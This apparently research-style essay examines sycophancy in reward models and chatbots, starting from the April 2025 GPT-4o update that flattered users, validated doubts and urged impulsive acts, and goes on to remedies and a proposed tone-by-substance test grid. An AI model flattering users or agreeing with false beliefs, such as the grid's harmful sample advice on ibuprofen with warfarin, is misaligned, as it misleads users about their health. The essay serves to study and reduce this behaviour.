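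On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update therefore affected the substance of its responses as well as their tone.

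The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It also says user ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a version of the model trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

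Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters prefer agreement more strongly when they wrote the question themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. This is a reason to be especially careful with ratings from ChatGPT's users, who rate replies to their own questions. These users also tend to rate replies before the consequences are known, so a patient could give reply A a thumbs-up the evening before having a bleed.

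Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. The user trial measured thumbs ratings and preferences between replies, so the agreeableness that training had increased could easily raise the model's scores.

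OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users come to dislike, but not with mistakes they never discover.

### Correcting the ranking

The easiest remedy is to add tone to the regression that ranks models. The regression then estimates how often each model would win if its replies had the same tone as its rivals'. This requires no new votes. When Chen and colleagues tried it, several models changed rank.

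If cheerful replies are also better, as Arena warned they might be, the correction removes credit for quality. The correction also affects only the leaderboard. It gives developers less reason to tune a model's tone, but a reward model trained on the same votes would still learn to favour the tone the voters favoured.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

To change the reward model itself, Bharadwaj and colleagues added conflict pairs, in which a superficial feature such as jargon appeared only in the worse reply. They took existing pairs in which neither reply had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the reply that people had rejected. The reward model then learned to prefer the other reply.

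Training on the new pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% of comparisons to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed. The models improved most on vagueness and jargon. But for sycophancy, the feature closest to tone, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen flattering replies slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that difference.

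Adding manufactured conflict pairs can easily overcorrect, because the response with better tone always loses to the one with better substance. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, raters chose better substance in six of the ten conflict pairs, which gave tone a weight of 0.90. Adding 20 manufactured pairs reduces that weight to 0.16. Adding 40 reduces it to −0.12, so the reward model starts to penalise good tone.

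Developers can reduce a model's weight on tone by training it on ties, which are pairs of replies that differ only in tone and are labelled equally good. Ties move the best-fitting weight on tone towards zero but never past it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the ties that most affect a model's reliance on the unwanted feature, which matters when a developer can train on only a few. The developer still has to decide that the two replies are equally good, and a patient who values kindness may disagree.

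### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, penalised a reward model for scoring a reply and its paraphrase differently. For each reply *y* with a target score *s* and a paraphrase *y*′, training minimised

(*r*(*y*) − *s*)² + 10(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))².

They tested the result on a benchmark before and after altering its text with typos, stray quotation marks, rephrasing and other changes that shouldn't affect which reply is better.

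| Type of question | Original text, standard training | Original text, equal-score training | Altered text, standard training | Altered text, equal-score training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Equal-score training made the model less accurate on the original text but usually more accurate on altered text. On safety questions, it was less accurate on both kinds of text, perhaps because the training data contained no examples aimed at safety.

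Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies. A language-model judge preferred the equal-score model's picks to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model had written the paraphrases, so its biases may have influenced both the training and the test.

None of the alterations turned a curt reply into a warm one. A developer could apply the method to tone by making the paraphrases warm and curt versions of the same advice. With a large enough penalty, the reward model would give tone almost no weight. A smaller penalty would leave tone some weight, but the developer would have to find the right size by trial and error.

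### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues changed reward models without retraining them. To find how a model represented hedging, they gave it answers that differed only in whether they began with an expression of doubt. They averaged the model's internal states for the hedged answers and for the direct ones, and took the difference as a direction, *p*. They then removed the part of each internal state *h* that lay along that direction:

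*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*,

where *p* has length 1 and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1.

After the correction, each model still preferred direct answers when it could identify the correct answer, but it preferred hedged answers when it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Removing a direction for length lowered it to 69.3%.

The right strength of correction varies between models. When Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence (low, medium or high), the correlation between the confidence a model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer rose from .18 to .39 in one reward model. In another, it fell from .35 to .13, because the correction also removed useful information.

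The method failed to correct reward models' tendency to favour agreement with users. The researchers used only questions that each model could answer correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this rate without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

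Fein and colleagues didn't test warmth, which could behave like hedging or like agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites studies that found independent directions for flattery and agreement inside language models. If reward models have them too, a developer might be able to remove flattery alone. But changing one behaviour may still affect another even if their directions are independent, since training on warm text made Ibrahim's models agree with more false beliefs.

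### Scoring tone and substance separately

A developer can also score tone and substance separately, as the FIGS judge does with sycophancy and acknowledgement, and choose how to combine the scores. The developer then sets the trade-off rate deliberately instead of leaving it to the data. The developer could also count tone only among replies that pass a safety check, so that reply A could not win by being sympathetic.

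This works only if the score for substance is reliable, and the separate correctness score tested on RM-Bench was reliable only on safety questions. It also requires clear instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the signals in preference data were mixed and largely appropriate, and traced the pressure towards sycophancy during training to the judge's scoring instructions. If the instructions are the cause, rewriting them should help more than collecting new ratings.

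Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower version that subtracts a penalty when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. If the only possible replies were A, which agrees that ibuprofen is fine, and B, which doesn't, the penalty would equal A's lead of 0.85. The chatbot would then give each reply as often as it did before training. The rest of the reward, including any credit for warmth, would stay the same. The penalty needs a detector to recognise both the false belief and the agreement, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved their result mathematically but didn't train a model with the penalty.

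### When one bias replaces another

A remedy can reduce one bias and increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted points for long replies. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

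Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and hedging adds words, so a length penalty further pushes the chatbot toward sounding sure. A penalty on warmth could also have side effects, though Lamparth and colleagues didn't test one. If sympathy no longer raises the score, training may push the chatbot toward confidence or formatting instead.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of replies can't always distinguish a remedy that works from one that only moves the problem, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. The difference appears only in the new replies that training or selection produces. They recommend running the corrected reward model with at least two chatbots and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed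 a bias without creating another.

### Would removing tone make chatbots cold?

One objection to reducing the weight of tone is that people want warmth, so a reward model that ignores it leaves out part of what they asked for. Li and colleagues, who introduced Arena's style correction, accept that people's preferences depend on a reply's style as well as its content.

Giving tone no weight doesn't necessarily make a chatbot cold, because training would not directly change its tone. Coldness is more likely when a remedy goes too far and gives tone a negative weight, or when curt replies score better for another reason, such as a length penalty. But a chatbot that started out cold would stay cold, and its users couldn't change that through their ratings.

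Experiments with prompts suggest that developers can keep most of the warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It reduced sycophancy in all four models, and none became worse at acknowledging what users had shared. But sycophancy failures were still 5 to 18 percentage points more common than under the purely factual prompt, and how much that matters depends on what users are asking about.

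*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* found that adapting tone to the task was better for honesty and for avoiding sycophancy than training for warmth throughout, which gave more consistent gains in empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they say it is an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

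OpenAI responded partly by offering users more choice of personality, since one default can't suit everyone. But a user who selects a friendlier personality still expects answers about warfarin to be just as accurate. Developers who offer this choice should test each personality's accuracy separately, including on messages from people who are upset and mistaken.

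## Predictions from the human research and a test for them

In the experiments on traits, a good trait improved the impression of a likeable person much more than that of a cruel one. If a reward model has learned the same pattern from its raters, warmth will add more to the score of a sound reply than to that of a harmful one. If a developer then corrects the model by subtracting a fixed amount for warmth, an amount that suits sound replies will be too large for harmful ones. To test this, researchers would need to score both good and bad advice in warm and curt versions.

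### Three rules for combining tone and substance

The simplest learner scores each reply with a fixed weighted sum of tone and substance, *aT* + *bS*, so warmth adds the same amount to the score whether the advice is good or bad.

Another learner averages tone and substance but gives more weight to whichever is worse. Birnbaum's rank-based account of traits works this way. For two qualities it amounts to

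score = *w* × (the worse one) + (1 − *w*) × (the better one),

with *w* between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 this is an ordinary average, and at 1 the better quality doesn't count at all.

Once a learner that discounts tone recognises that advice is harmful, it either gives the kind words no credit or holds them against the writer, as people did with flatterers who mistreated their subordinates.

These rules make different predictions about two replies that give the same harmful advice, one warmly and one curtly. A fixed sum scores the warm reply higher, by the same margin as if the advice were sound. Putting extra weight on the worse quality narrows that margin. Discounting eliminates it or puts the curt reply ahead. The table illustrates these predictions with invented rewards.

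| Learner | Harmful, curt | Harmful, warm | Sound, curt | Sound, warm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra weight on the worse quality | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Discounting | −2 | −2.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fixed sum led by tone | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The interaction is the number of points warmth adds to sound advice minus the number it adds to harmful advice. For the discounting learner, warmth adds 1 point to sound advice and subtracts 0.5 from harmful advice, so the interaction is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5.

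The learner with extra weight on the worse quality counts it twice as much as the better one. Tone gets a third of the weight in a harmful reply, where the advice is worse than the tone, and two thirds in a sound reply, where the tone is worse. Warmth therefore adds half as much to a harmful reply as to a sound one.

Like the other fixed sum, the tone-led learner has an interaction of zero, but it fails on the conflict pair. It adds 2.5 points for warmth and only 2 for sound advice, so it scores the warm, harmful reply (0.5) above the curt, sound one (0). An interaction of zero therefore doesn't show that a learner is safe, because the interaction measures only how the learner combines tone and substance. The conflict pair tests whether tone can outweigh an error of this size.

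A reversal, in which warmth lowers the score of harmful advice, is the most informative result. Better tone never lowers a score under the formula above, so a reversal rules out that formula and any other fixed sum that gives tone a positive weight. A gap that only shrinks or closes is less informative because it could come from either discounting or a *w* close to 1.

Anderson's looser rule, which gives every item its own weight, can produce a reversal without any suspicion of the writer. If curtness has a very large weight, it pulls the average away from "dangerous" and towards "merely unpleasant". But with the same weight, curtness would also greatly lower the ratings of sound replies, and this would be visible in the other half of the table.

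### Existing evidence for each rule

Yazan and colleagues came closest to this test with human participants. Warmth had about the same effect on agreement with wrong answers as with right ones, much as a fixed sum predicts, but with 199 participants the experiment was too small to rule out the alternatives. The same design would need roughly 1,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 in log odds between the two effects.

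In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimate how accurate each reply was, which earlier analyses of Arena votes did not do. They had one language model score replies from 0 to 10 for accuracy and another classify their tone, then fitted a model of users' choices to 115,396 votes. A positive tone raised the log odds of a reply being chosen by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.02, while dropping from a perfect accuracy score to 3 lowered them by 1.3. With everything else equal, a positive reply would beat one without a positive tone about 51% of the time, and a perfectly accurate reply would beat one that scored 3 about 79% of the time.

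The average Arena voter therefore seems unlikely to accept a serious error in exchange for a cheerful tone. But tone wasn't randomly assigned, and the model assumes that the effects of tone and accuracy add together, so it can't test whether they do.

The penalty for losing a point of accuracy was also larger at the bottom of the scale, about 1.0 for a fall from 2 to 1 compared with 0.13 for a fall from 10 to 9. Voters therefore penalized serious errors more than small ones. This doesn't show that they gave bad items extra weight, which would make warmth count for less beside a serious error. They could penalize serious errors severely and still give every cheerful reply the same small bonus.

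In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) provide part of the evidence for reward models. They tested a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice, matched for length and hedging. It always scored the sound reply higher, by 37 points on average. On medical pairs in which both replies were sound, it scored the politer one higher only 40% of the time, and the average gap was about 1 point. Politeness would have to count far more in harmful replies than in sound ones to close a gap of 37 points. But Puri and Prakash didn't compare polite and rude versions of the same harmful advice, so their results don't show whether it does.

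Pulipaka and colleagues' test of six styles has a similar gap. It includes correct warm replies, correct cold replies and incorrect flattering replies, but no incorrect cold replies.

*SteerRM* (2026), which reduces reward models' reliance on formatting, offers a hint that style counts for less when harm is obvious. Suppressing the internal features that respond to formatting changed one reward model's accuracy on safety questions by only 0.8 points, which the paper attributes to strong content signals dominating. But a model that gives formatting the same weight in every case could produce the same result. If the safe reply leads by a wide margin, removing a small formatting bonus changes the scores but not which reply wins.

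Some evidence suggests that language models don't simply add up cues. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) examined how language models acting as jurors respond to defendants' statements. A juror's affinity with the defendant softened the judgment more when the statement was both emotional and remorseful. Adding cues with fixed weights would give affinity the same effect regardless of the statement. However, all three cues favoured the defendant, so the result doesn't show how models weigh kindness against harm when the two conflict.

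Some chatbot users are suspicious of warmth. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* describes 18 caregivers who rejected any empathetic language from an AI as performative or manipulative, and who found the chatbot less credible when it was warm. But they objected to warmth from a machine in general, not only when it came with bad advice. If they objected equally whether the advice was good or bad, their weight on tone would be negative, but the interaction between tone and substance would still be zero.

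Counting changed verdicts can also be misleading. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* added emotional language to the better reply in some pairs and the worse reply in others. Suppose this language lowers any reply's score by one point. Adding it to the better reply can change which reply wins, while adding it to the worse one only widens the gap. The count would then suggest that emotion is penalized differently in good and bad replies, even though the penalty is the same. Comparing two versions of the same advice avoids this problem.

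### Why two tones are not enough

A test with only warm and curt replies can miss some discounting. Suppose warmth normally adds 1 point to a neutral reply's score and curtness subtracts 1, but the learner ignores any tone that clashes with the advice. Warmth then adds nothing when the advice is harmful, and curtness subtracts nothing when it is sound. Warm replies score 1 point higher than curt ones in both cases, so comparing the two gaps doesn't reveal the discounting.

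| | Curt | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score when advice is harmful | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in score when advice is sound | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The warm reply scores 1 point higher than the curt one in both rows, so the interaction is zero and the learner looks like a fixed sum. The difference from a fixed sum is visible only in the neutral replies.

A fuller test would use five tones, from very curt to effusive, and five levels of substance. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, the levels might be:

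1. Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, so take it as often as you need.
2. Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin for a few days.
3. Some people on warfarin prefer to avoid ibuprofen.
4. Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin.
5. Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed to it. Paracetamol is a safer choice, at the lowest dose that controls the pain.

Writing one reply for every combination gives 25 replies to each question, which form 300 pairs. In 100 of those pairs, one reply is better in both tone and substance. Another 100 are conflict pairs, and the remaining 100 differ only in tone or only in substance. Researchers would repeat this for perhaps 200 questions on different subjects, all with answers that an expert can check.

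### Writing and checking the replies

The safest method is to decide on the claims first, write them in a neutral tone, and then add warmth or curtness, because language models are better at adding an attribute than removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), direct rewrites scored 9.4 out of 10 for adding an attribute and 8.0 for removing one. The neutral replies should also be rewritten, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, so that rewriting itself doesn't distinguish them from the warm and curt ones.

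A language model that writes harmful advice and sound advice in the same pass may also give them contrasting styles. Puri and Prakash avoided this by generating the two in separate passes.

The test needs to control length closely. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that making a reply one standard deviation longer had an effect of 0.39, nearly ten times that of a positive tone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a test set in which the rejected reply is at most twice as long as the chosen one. That limit is too loose for measuring an effect as small as tone's.

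Expressing sympathy makes warm replies longer, and a curt reply padded to the same length may stop seeming curt. Researchers could pad the curt replies with a neutral restatement of the question, and include some shorter versions to estimate the effect of length directly. Formatting is easier to control, since every reply can be plain text.

Replies in different tones should also contain the same referrals. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) analysed a reward that predicted users' satisfaction. Cautious phrases and refusals lowered that reward, and advice to see a professional lowered it in two of the settings. If "ask a pharmacist" appeared only in the curt replies, a learner's penalty for the referral could look like a penalty for the tone.

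People who don't know the purpose of the study should then compare versions of the same advice and say whether the claims have changed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a precedent. Its raters compared answers before and after a change in emotional tone, and their average score for factual consistency was 3.02 on a scale centred on 3. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.30 of the centre as equivalent. Setting a margin in advance is better than relying on the lack of a significant difference, which can result from a small study. But an average near 3 could still hide some rewrites that gained content and others that lost it, so researchers should also discard those rewrites.

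Style might also leak a reply's level of substance, and a simple classifier can check for this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained such classifiers to tell good replies from bad ones using only features of style. If one could predict the level of substance in this test, a learner could do the same without understanding the advice.

### Measuring each cue alone

*But it sounded confident* shows why researchers need to measure tone separately. The study varied whether chatbots' medical advice was confident or tentative and found that tone had little effect. But its 115 participants generally thought the chatbots sounded confident even when the advice was tentative, so the weak effect may mean only that the two tones weren't different enough.

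Researchers should therefore measure the strength of each cue before combining them, as Argyle and colleagues did with words and delivery. One group of people could rate the warmth of replies that all give the same sound advice. Pharmacists or other experts could rate how dangerous the claims are without any tone around them. The ratings should come from people, because automatic measures can fail badly. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, an automatic warmth score disagreed with human judgments in most cases, even when one reply was plainly empathetic and the other terse.

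The five levels probably won't be evenly spaced, so the analysis should use the measured strengths instead of the numbers one to five.

### Asking which reply is correct

Researchers should also ask language-model judges and human raters which reply gives the correct advice. For a model, this should be a separate request, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so that its answer can't influence its verdict. A discounting rule applies only when the judge has recognised the harm, so researchers should look for the rule mainly in those cases.

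They should ask the question about every tone, to check whether warmth makes judges less likely to recognise dangerous advice, as it may have in Yazan's experiment.

A reward model can't answer questions, but its scores for the neutral replies are a rough substitute. If it doesn't score the safe neutral reply above the dangerous neutral one, we can infer little from its score for the dangerous warm reply about how it weighs tone against harm.

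### Fitting the trade-off rate

With the measured strengths of tone and substance, centred on zero, researchers can fit

score = *q* + *aT* + *bS* + *dTS*,

where *q* is a separate baseline for each question. The effect of one more unit of warmth is then *a* + *dS*. If *d* is zero, the learner uses a fixed sum and *a*/*b* is its trade-off rate everywhere. If *d* is positive, warmth is worth less as the advice gets worse, and *a* + *dS* may fall below zero for dangerous advice. A single rate would then be misleading, so researchers should report one for each level of substance. They should also plot all 25 averages, because this formula can miss bends like the one in the example with neutral replies.

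Even if tone and substance are added with fixed weights, a positive tone may not always offset the same number of accuracy points. In Fradkin and colleagues' estimates, the penalty for a drop in accuracy from 8 to 7 was only 0.05, while the penalty for a drop from 4 to 3 was about 0.54. A positive tone, at 0.04, could therefore make up for about four fifths of a point near the top of the scale but less than a tenth of a point near the bottom. They estimated the penalty for each step separately, and a test with five levels of substance would allow the same approach.

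Two hundred questions with 25 replies each would produce 5,000 scores, but the uncertainty should reflect the number of questions, because replies to the same question share its subject and difficulty. Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly drawing a new sample of whole questions and refitting the formula. A test with only a few questions could give very different results depending on which ones it used, because errors differ greatly in how easy they are to spot. In *But it sounded confident*, 36% of participants thought one piece of wrong advice about a headache was accurate, compared with 11% for wrong advice about heartburn.

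If *b* is close to zero, *a*/*b* can become very large or change sign from one sample to the next. Researchers should therefore report *a* and *b* as well as their ratio.

### Human raters on the same grid

Having people judge the same replies would show whether a model learned its weight on tone from raters or acquired it some other way. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices with people's on the same pairs and found that the models overvalued length. The models chose the longer reply 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time.

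Each rater should see only one version of most questions, in random order. *But it sounded confident* showed everyone all 15 scenarios in a fixed order, including three about each health problem, so earlier scenarios may have influenced later answers. Some raters should also see the medical guidance beside the replies. If discounting depends on recognising harm, it should be stronger in that group.

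An average across raters can resemble a rule that none of them uses. If half of them rate warm, harmful advice 1 point higher than the curt version and the other half rate it 1 point lower, the average gap is zero, as if everyone had ignored the tone. Such a split is realistic, given the caregivers who rejected all warmth from an AI. Raters also vary in how much they care about substance. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 16% of Arena users put no weight on the accuracy scores, though some of that may reflect errors by the model that scored accuracy. Each rater should therefore judge enough replies for researchers to estimate individual weights, or at least to tell groups of raters apart.

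### What should happen as the mix of replies changes

The lens model adds a prediction that researchers can test without new replies. They can select replies from the grid to make three test sets, the first with a positive correlation between tone and substance, the second with none, and the third with a negative one. A learner that gives tone positive weight should be less accurate on the second set than on the first, and least accurate on the third, as the judge in the earlier lens-model example was.

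If a learner ignored tone, its performance would stay the same, and if it penalised warmth, its performance would improve. A drop in performance would show that tone influences the learner, but not which of the three rules caused the drop.

The test sets should have equally large gaps in substance. Otherwise accuracy might fall simply because the errors became harder to detect.

Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench results fit this prediction for length and formatting, since most of the reward models discussed earlier did worse when the wrong reply had the more elaborate style. Researchers don't seem to have run the equivalent test for warmth.

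*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) is a looser parallel. The study varied how strongly a question's wording correlated with the kind of fact it asked for. As the correlation grew stronger, most methods for detecting a model's false answers became less reliable, and one fell from nearly perfect to poor. But the study changed the correlation in the data that models learned from, whereas the lens-model prediction is about what happens when the learner stays the same and the test changes.

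### Arbitrary reward scales

Reward models score replies on different scales, so an interaction of 1.5 may be large in one model and trivial in another. Puri and Prakash trained their reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the politer one was labeled as the right choice. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3, yet the model still preferred the sound reply in 90.5% of pairs. Researchers comparing models should divide each interaction by that model's gap between sound and harmful advice.

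The scale can also be uneven within one model, as critics suspected of the ratings in Birnbaum's experiments. If we halve all distances below −1 for the fixed sum in the table of invented rewards, the harmful, curt reply moves from −2 to −1.5 and the other scores don't change. Warmth now adds 0.5 to harmful advice and 1 to sound advice, as if the learner gave extra weight to the worse quality. But an uneven scale can't create a reversal or change the winner of a conflict pair, so those results are more trustworthy than the size of an interaction.

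A judge that gives marks out of ten may also give every harmful reply a 1, so the warm and curt versions score the same even if the judge prefers one. Making the judge choose between the two harmful replies, shown in both orders, would reveal that preference.

The prompt can also change how leniently a judge scores overall. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% under a basic prompt to 52.4% under a long, detailed one, although accuracy was similar. A stricter prompt could push more of the harmful replies to the bottom of the scale and make a judge appear to give tone less weight.

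### When tone changes the meaning

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which apologetic language shifted language-model judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. The judges may favor politeness, or they may associate apologies with refusals. Researchers should therefore express warmth in several ways, such as sympathy, thanks and encouragement, and check that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

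A curt version can also give stronger advice, not just sound less friendly. "Take it" is a firmer recommendation than "you could take it". Blind checkers should look for changes in confidence as well as in facts. The auditing prompt in *BiasReducer* (2026) flags confidence only when it exceeds what the evidence supports, which is a useful distinction.

Even a reversal could occur without judges suspecting the writer. In Yazan's experiment, warmth made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. A judge thinking about the consequences could therefore score the warm version of dangerous advice lower because more patients would follow it. To distinguish this from discounting, researchers could ask judges whether the writer meant well and, separately, how likely a patient would be to take the advice.

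### From adjectives to whole replies

The predictions about extra weight come mostly from experiments in which people read two or three adjectives about a stranger. Participants in Birnbaum's experiments knew the person was malicious because they had read it in the description. In a reply, the harmful part may be a single clause that looks like ordinary advice, while the tone runs through every sentence. A judge may therefore notice the tone and miss the harm, which is unlikely when the description is only a few adjectives long.

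The judgments also differ, because people dislike a cruel person for their character but can mark down a reply that recommends ibuprofen without forming any view of its writer. If the predictions fail for whole replies, the reason may be that people combine pieces of advice differently from traits, so the failure would not by itself show that the models are unlike people.

A useful intermediate step would be to have the same raters and language-model judges evaluate short descriptions, such as "a friendly adviser whose advice is dangerous", before they judge full replies. If they weight bad qualities more heavily than good ones in the descriptions but not in the replies, the adjectives are probably responsible. Even if people and models both show this pattern, they may reach their judgments differently, because a reward model can reproduce its raters' discounting without representing anyone's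 motives.
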